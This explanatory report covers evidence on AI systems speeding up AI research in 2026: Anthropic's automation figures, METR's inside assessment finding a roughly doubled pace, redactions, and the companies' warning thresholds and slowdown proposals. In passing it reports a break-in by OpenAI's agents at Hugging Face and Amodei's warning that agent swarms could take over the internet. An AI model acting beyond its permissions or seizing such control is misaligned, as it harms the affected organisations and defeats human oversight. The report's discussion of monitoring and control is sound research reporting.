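The rise from under 1% to 26% could look sudden only because of how the scale works. A small improvement can move many tasks past a threshold at once, as it can with the exact-match scores behind many reported emergent abilities. The company's own models produced the ratings, so someone else needs to check them, especially since they are based on written records, which may omit work that people do in conversation.

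The speed of research can't be calculated from this share alone, even if the share is accurate. If the 26% is a share of working time, and AI did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). Real gains could be larger because AI also speeds up the work it collaborates on.

OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, on 6 September 2026. The company announced that it had built an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

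eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that one of OpenAI's figures, 3.1 workdays of agent work, shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The OpenAI data that Naam used illustrate the difference, since token use grew far faster than the number of experiments.

Many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected deciding what to research to be harder for AI than carrying research out. Neither company's headline figure measures whether AI is getting better at this, but Anthropic tested it on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic gave several models the work up to that point and asked each to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was told how the session ended, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the best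 model of November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

The 64% win rate comes from moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 others, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is therefore better evidence than the 64%. A test like this might warn of a stronger feedback loop earlier than a code count would, because judgement is one of the skills that would have to improve before AI could run research alone.

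### Much more code, somewhat more software

Economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared programmers' activity with the software that reached users. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

If 2.8 times the activity produces 1.3 times the releases, and the same relationship held at Anthropic, eight times the code would produce about 1.7 times the output, well below Kwa's estimate. This comparison is very rough, because ordinary software firms differ from AI companies and a release is not a research result, but it supports Rush's suspicion that much of the extra code adds little.

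In research, the closest equivalent to counting releases is counting discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Rush, collected public records from several fields in August and checked whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026.

The sharpest change was in the number of security flaws found. The maintainers of cURL, a program for transferring data, disclosed nine flaws in 2025 and 36 from January to late June 2026. The number disclosed in the encryption software OpenSSL rose from six in 2025 to 39 from January to early August 2026. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45% more flaws than in the previous six months but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited, though exploitation often comes months after disclosure.

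Mathematics had probably sped up too. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month almost doubled between January and July, but nobody knows how valuable the extra papers are. METR therefore checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped to solve or partly solve three of the problems in 2026, which it called weak evidence. The evidence became stronger in November, when Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of those lists.

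METR found no clear acceleration in making algorithms more efficient, although this is the field closest to AI research. It examined seven long-running records, including the playing strength of a chess program and the speed of optimisation software. In another, the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Training time has fallen roughly 700-fold since 2019, and the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that reduction.

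In Anthropic's own test, Claude also had to speed up code that trains a small model. Its average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's starting code left a lot of room for improvement, while competitors had already spent years improving nanoGPT. AI companies have also spent years improving their own training code, so the nanoGPT result may be the better guide to how much AI could improve it.

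METR suggests several reasons why fields differ. People may have spent far more money on using AI to find security flaws, or AI may be better at finding them. Companies may also be keeping efficiency gains secret. If so, outsiders could miss the acceleration that matters most, because research inside a company could speed up while the public record stayed flat.

Academic papers don't yet provide a clear sign of faster AI research either. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) found that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI, but that papers did not seem to contain more results. Output per author had risen since late 2022, mostly because papers listed more co-authors.

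### Which signs move first

A company hands work to AI before that work produces results, so measures of activity tend to rise first. These measures are also the easiest to inflate. The table lists the signs roughly from earliest to latest.

| Sign | When it moves | How easily it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and agent workdays | As soon as staff delegate work | Very easily, because it measures effort |
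| Lines of merged code | Within weeks | Very easily, because AI can write long or unneeded code |
| Staff estimates | Within weeks | Easily, because people overrate AI's help and confuse speed with value |
| Share of work that AI leads | Within months | Easily, because it depends on the rater and the cut-off |
| Tests of research judgement | With each new model | Moderately, because an AI judges a small set of cases |
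| Randomised trials | After several months | Less than the others if people take part fully, but refusals now hide gains |
| Software releases and public discoveries | Months or years later | Less easily, but companies can keep discoveries secret |

At Anthropic, the early signs correctly indicated that research was speeding up. Code per person was climbing steeply by the first quarter of 2026, when the company still put AI's effect well short of doubling its pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR estimated in November that the overall pace of progress had roughly doubled. Someone who watched the code count would have had more than six months' warning, but little idea how large the effect was.

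A rise in code output alone could just mean that staff have found a new way to produce code. Research is much more likely to be accelerating if scores on tests of research judgement and the number of successful experiments rise too.

### What companies would have to report

Several groups have proposed that companies track such signs together. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list metrics and suggest who should collect each. Companies could easily record how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power and what share of research spending goes on capital rather than people. With more effort, they could track how researchers spend their time.

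Other metrics on the list concern human control, including how often AI makes or informs high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do and how often they subvert the research process. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would be especially worried if companies relied on AI for more important decisions while finding more defects in its work. They also want companies to compare automation in safety and capabilities research, because if only capabilities research sped up, there would be less time to make new systems safe.

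Companies may not want to publish figures that would help their competitors. The paper therefore suggests that governments could collect some of these figures confidentially and publish only industry totals, while outside groups could estimate staff numbers and computing power from public sources.

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supports collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. It found that existing evidence is too limited to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It also warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

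The companies released more information during 2026, but in October *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, still found no systematic reporting. The missing figures include the share of research that AI has automated, the computing power used for experiments directed by AI, and how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic's figure of 26% partly fills the first gap, but only for that company.

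Anthropic plans to publish its new measures regularly, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Regular figures would show a trend, but outsiders still couldn't check the messages and documents behind them. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also planned to have outside evaluators work inside it, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'.

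## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR staff were already studying Anthropic's internal data when the company announced those plans in September 2026. They worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change came from AI helping with the research.

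Anthropic had invited METR. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the process began earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work but accepts access to their models and free use of them.

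METR's list of what it received, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself. It held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew the most at the company about measuring the speedup, collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help made the assessment possible, but much of the information therefore came through a few people. The Indian Express reports that METR described its pipeline of information as relatively narrow and said Anthropic had refused a small number of its requests.

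Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though they were still very uncertain and disagreed about parts of the evidence. METR had reasons to expect a more modest result, because research tends to get harder as it advances and progress has depended heavily on adding compute. A marked acceleration would therefore probably require a remarkable increase in some other input, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's report.

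### About twice the earlier pace

METR's main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In April, Anthropic had estimated the earlier rate at about 15.5 points a year. If METR's baseline was similar, the new rate is about 29 points a year (interval roughly 23 to 43).

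METR concluded that Anthropic had made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that at the start of those two earlier years, in late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo or search the web. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app.

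A ratio of two slopes can depend heavily on how an analyst fits the lines, as Anthropic's own ratios did in April. METR therefore repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with different sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still showed progress at about twice the earlier pace.

METR's overall judgement is also that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the interval for the index because a fitted line can be precise even if the scores are an imperfect guide to what the models can do. The difference matters for planning because a year would bring as much progress as about 16 months did before at the low end of the range, and as much as three years did at the high end.

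### Three models the public had not seen

As Mowshowitz explains, the scores of released models alone are consistent with a less worrying explanation, in which capabilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. METR could test that explanation against Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic had kept internal. According to The Indian Express, these models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively.

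A model finished six months after Mythos Preview should score about 8 points above it if Mythos Preview was only a one-off step, or about 15 points above it if the rate had doubled. The internal models fit the doubled rate better. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models, to 1.9.

The estimate therefore changed little, but the single-step explanation became much harder to defend. Models 3 and 4 are probably the main reason, because Model 2 scored only slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the index.

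An outsider with METR's statistical skill would have had to wait for Anthropic to release these models or their successors. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the acceleration is visible only to someone whose data include the internal models. The delay is most dangerous if a self-improvement loop is under way, because the company can use an internal model to build the next one while outsiders are still measuring the last public release.

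### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR had training-compute figures for many parts of Anthropic's work and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration in the index. More training compute makes models better, and Anthropic has been using more of it, but its compute was also growing before October 2025. Steady growth would have continued the earlier steady rise in the index, so compute could explain the steeper rise only if it had started growing faster.

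A rough calculation suggests that such a cause would have been hard to miss. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points on Epoch's public index. If Anthropic's index behaves similarly and extra compute has the same effect as extra efficiency, an extra 14 points a year would require the annual growth factor of training compute to be almost nine times what it was before.

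METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez mentions a hiring spree, a large new supply of data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers. None of them explains why the acceleration lasted. New data, for example, would have helped only until the company had used it, and progress should then have slowed again.

AI's contribution, by contrast, seems to have kept growing. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speedup. Some of the evidence is public. The acceleration seems to have started around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Several researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their areas, and one described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR also heard of early signs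 that Claude was doing research independently in several parts of the training process.

The match in timing is weak evidence by itself, because METR believes other things were also speeding up progress that autumn. The interviews are more informative about how AI helps, but an employee can't easily tell what the whole company would have achieved without it. The public report omits most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% figure.

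The 80% is a share of the speedup, which makes it easy to misread as a share of all progress. Let S be the present pace compared with the earlier one, and let a be AI's share of the increase. The factor by which AI multiplies the pace is then

F = S / (1 + (1 − a) × (S − 1))

If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is the figure forecasters took from the report in November. METR's written conclusion is only that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, so the table also shows the result if AI's share is one half.

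| Present pace compared with the earlier one | AI's effect if it caused half of the increase | AI's effect if it caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.13 times | 1.23 times |
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.67 times |
| 3 times | 1.50 times | 2.14 times |

Within METR's stated uncertainty, AI's effect could therefore be anything from a useful 13% gain to more than a doubling. The formula leaves out whatever benefit researchers got from the AI they were already using before October 2025.

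### Staff who say they are twelve times as productive

In the assessment's most dramatic result, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research explained what such a claim would mean. On one straightforward reading, the company would benefit equally if, instead of using AI, each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. A twelvefold gain would correspond to 12 hours of work in every hour. Redwood Research's author considered even a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely.

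METR gives the polls little weight because it finds such reports hard to interpret. In its May review of Anthropic's earlier staff survey, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The Slack polls also covered people using the best internal model, whose gains may not be typical of the whole company.

METR still describes the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but this is a loose test. Ajeya Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes between four and about ten times as much research labour, so the surveys could still be compatible with a doubling if staff were overstating their productivity by a factor of two or even three.

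### Bottlenecks over the next twelve months

Whether the pace keeps rising depends on whether the company runs short of something that AI labour can't replace. METR examined the supply of algorithmic improvements, training compute, experiment compute, and data. It found no evidence that a shortage of any of these would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months.

Compute for experiments is the most disputed item on that list. METR had access to data on it that Cunningham and colleagues lacked when they called the existing findings inconclusive. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so economists can't use it to improve their models.

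METR is not confident in its assessment. Its understanding of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information, and it warns that it may be missing important ones. It also can't rule out a much faster pace within six months, according to Rodriguez.

A year without bottlenecks would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic keeps buying chips and hiring people. But the finding does make it less likely that a shortage of data or compute will slow progress and give companies and governments more time to prepare.

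### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether a finding depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

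The missing material includes a detailed description of the data METR saw, the bottleneck analysis and most of the case for the 80% figure. Readers can judge whether a steeper line fits the published index results, but they can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from the effects of hiring, new data or human ideas. They also have to take METR's word that the unpublished evidence strengthened the case for a doubling.

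METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for such important questions. Publishing all the evidence might not have produced agreement, because much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it. But publication would have let outside experts try other interpretations.

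McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second reason is serious, because if a particular technique is producing the speedup, explaining it publicly could speed up every competitor. But the same reason would justify hiding the strongest evidence of a runaway loop, which governments would most need to see. Mowshowitz therefore supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers read the full report without publishing it.

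CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate arrangement in which Anthropic agreed to narrower redactions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. The two sides may still disagree about the same kind of material, because the technical details that explain a speedup can be both trade secrets and the best evidence of danger.

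### Doubts about the doubling

Several critics think the published scores exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he reads the index as showing progress at about 1.4 times the earlier pace.

This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute. A company can increase compute at the same average rate as before but in large steps, one of which may fall in the middle of the year an analyst is measuring. The effect can also be about as large as Ord suggests. A five-point jump halfway through the year adds about 7.5 points to the measured annual rate. Subtracting that from 29 points a year leaves about 22, or 1.4 times the old rate.

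Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion and had become prominent only because Anthropic redacted the rest. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers who trust METR should therefore put the figure above Ord's 1.4, while those who accept only what they can check have good reason to stay close to it. With AI responsible for 80% of the increase, Ord's figure would mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.3-fold.

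METR says it could also be overestimating the acceleration because the earlier rate may have been unusually low. There are signs that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was slow for the industry, and its recent speedup looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. In the second case, earlier Claude models were better than their scores indicated, and part of the recent rise would reflect better test performance rather than faster research.

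Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who modelled separate returns for efficiency and capability, tried to check METR's result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced. The check is useful support because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's redacted evidence, although public data can't show how much of the speedup AI caused.

METR limits its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. Naam thinks benchmarks systematically favour clear-cut tasks and notes that Anthropic has not released real-world usage data as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such data, nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude's rate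 of improvement on everyday research has doubled too.

The index can also err in the other direction, by missing progress. METR notes that growth in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR lists this kind of gap between scores and real-world effects as one reason it might be underestimating the acceleration. Another is that there are signs some growth rates had risen again recently.

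### Compute spending and two kinds of recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that colleagues in the industry were sceptical of the assessment. Some complained that it lacked rigour, which they blamed partly on the redactions. Others questioned what was causing Anthropic's capabilities to grow, observing that its spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster.

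METR's answer about training compute covers only part of this objection. Ball points out that Anthropic also needs inference compute, which runs the AI systems that write its software, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results. Every leading company has greatly increased its inference compute since METR's baseline period. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

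METR's claim that AI caused most of the speedup is consistent with more spending on agents, because AI does the work through those agents. If better models supplied most of the extra research, the next generation could bring another speedup on the same chips, but if most of it came from buying more chips to run more agents, the pace will depend on how long Anthropic can keep increasing its budget. METR saw figures for spending on agents, but its public conclusions don't separate the contribution of better models from that of more agents.

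Ball distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input for making more or better versions of itself. Railways did this when they carried the materials for laying more track. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor, which Ball says has never happened. Ball accepts METR's assessment as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. People probably still specify most of the tasks, following their managers' goals.

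METR's findings support this description of the present. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish reads the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Those figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the projection is only as reliable as those ratings.

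A loop can speed up without being strong in Ball's sense, because each cycle can get shorter while a person still sets the goals. Ball agrees that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than anyone has yet seen and make the most capable systems considerably more dangerous. Human control over the goals is still an important difference, because people who direct the work can decide to slow it down.

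It is harder to tell whether the pace is still rising. METR compared one year with an earlier period, which can show that progress sped up but says little about how the pace changed within that year. Mowshowitz, who had expected a result like METR's, asked in *Quickly, There's No Time* whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. Scores from a few more models could make the line look like a steady doubled rate or the start of a much steeper curve, and Anthropic will see those scores before outsiders do.

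## Company warning thresholds and the slowdown of autumn 2026

Anthropic will see the next scores first, so much depends on what it has already decided to do about them. The leading AI companies have written down warning thresholds, levels of capability or acceleration at which they will take extra precautions. Setting these levels in advance should let a company respond to a worrying result without first arguing about whether it is worrying.

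OpenAI explained the need for this in 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the company described an AI that gets better at improving itself with each improvement, and warned that the burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". A threshold helps only if the company recognises before the burst is over that its AI has reached it.

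### Where the companies drew their lines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. It could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or achieve what it calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

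For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline pace. It compares its pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest progress it has sustained without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling caused by hiring alone would not count. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

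The first comparison can make the threshold stricter than it sounds. METR's best guesses for October put Anthropic at twice its old pace but only 1.67 times the pace it would have managed without AI. To double that no-AI pace, the company would have to reach 2.4 times its old pace. On these numbers, whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depends on which comparison is used.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and set two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. Google DeepMind set two levels of its own in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

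| Level | What meets it | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Strengthens security, monitors its own AI development and assesses alignment systematically |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strengthens security |
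| OpenAI, Critical | AI does research at a superhuman level, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The company has used AI to make progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthens security and reviews the case for safety before large-scale use, including inside the company |
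| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with tighter security |

OpenAI's Critical level has the strictest consequence, but its speed test is slow to trigger. A company moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of 2024 progress if it waited three months to see whether the pace lasted. If its pace had only quadrupled, it would not meet the test.

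Deciding whether a model has reached the High level takes more judgement. For example, whether OpenAI's "research intern" is as useful as a mid-career engineer depends on which tasks one counts.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required it to upgrade its safeguards when it reached certain thresholds. Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy in February 2026. The current text separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

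Zinner lists Anthropic's plans for itself. The company wants to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, and aims for its internal tests to find more ways round its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. These plans would make an acceleration safer and easier to follow but would do little to slow it.

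### Two risk reports and two reviews

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold. It also judged that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

Part of the problem was the small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the company had overlooked a danger that could arise earlier, because AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

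METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It kept its verdict on Anthropic's argument in the updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. A company that reaches the right conclusion with a weak argument could reuse that argument a few months later and be wrong.

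By the next report, Anthropic had updated the threshold, a change listed in its *Risk Report* (2026). The company again decided that it had not reached the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in August that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed AI had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

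METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November, alongside its main assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR had seen the private version of the August report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

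No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. If every estimate were proportionally as uncertain as METR's later figure of 1.9 from the index, only a central estimate below about 1.4 would rule out a doubling, and only one above about 2.5 would confirm it. A company that waited for clear proof could therefore pass the threshold well before it had to admit doing so.

The wording "observe or expect" helps because it lets Anthropic act on a forecast, but it also gives the company more discretion because Anthropic makes that forecast. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the November assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

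### "Imminently", then "met"

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had happened before.

In the same amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company based this warning on internal estimates and on the models it expected to build, not on current ones. The company was considering policy changes that would keep people in charge of developing its most advanced models. It also told investors that it did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build successive generations without meaningful human oversight.

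In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", again because of future models and its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, it had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

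Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A paragraph in a share prospectus is also an odd place to report reaching a threshold meant to warn people, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

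Outsiders can't check the determination either, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions, promised a company report on the speed of progress and on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

### Did the warning come in time?

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to say so. At twice the old pace, those 17 weeks produced roughly as much progress as 34 weeks used to. The company also finished training Models 3 and 4 in that time, so it had two more generations of internal AI to use before it acknowledged the change.

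If most of the researchers were right and the crossing came later, the record looks better, because a determination based on expected models may come before the crossing, as an early warning should. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is correct. Anthropic has admitted that it previously recognised an acceleration only afterwards, which is some reason to take the first account seriously.

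The time needed to respond is easier to estimate. Anthropic allowed at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment before training its next model. Going by the July date, it took nearly three times that minimum to recognise the change. Even on the more favourable account, the company needed warning at least six weeks before the acceleration became dangerous.

Anthropic acted before its formal determination. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the company's announcements, points out that the filing of 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month. The delay was meant to protect the new model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Anthropic made the decision at least 15 days before determining that it had met the threshold, so the threshold can't have triggered the delay.

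### The call to pace the frontier

Months earlier, in July, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They noted that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

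Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that capabilities were improving too quickly, partly with AI's help, and that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. One of his examples was the break-in that summer by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Too little, too late*, he also warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, a claim that sceptics doubted.

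Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them to check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, those countries would seek agreements with others, including China, perhaps starting with a narrow ban on uses such as making biological weapons.

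Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. But US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins overall, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". People close to Trump asked why the companies didn't slow down on their own.

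Anthropic's October filing, as described in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests that the company was willing to host evaluators but would adopt the rest of the plan only if its rivals did too. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed to "close the loop", which Mowshowitz takes to mean recursive self-improvement. On that reading, Anthropic was asking for a limit on a process it had told investors was essential to its business.

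### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of postponement

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless taken some steps alone. It had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is "substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

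The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so its staff and AI agents could keep finding improvements for the next model. Other companies also kept working.

Despite this estimate, the delay is useful if Anthropic uses the six weeks well, because the company will then have better protection against theft and better alignment methods when it trains the model. But the delay gives the rest of the world very little extra time to prepare.

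Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. The pause may protect the public, but it doesn't slow a loop that runs on internal models. It also leaves outsiders with fewer new scores for their trend lines.

When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. This was the measure aimed most directly at the loop in which models help build more capable models. Amodei described the rule as an experiment.

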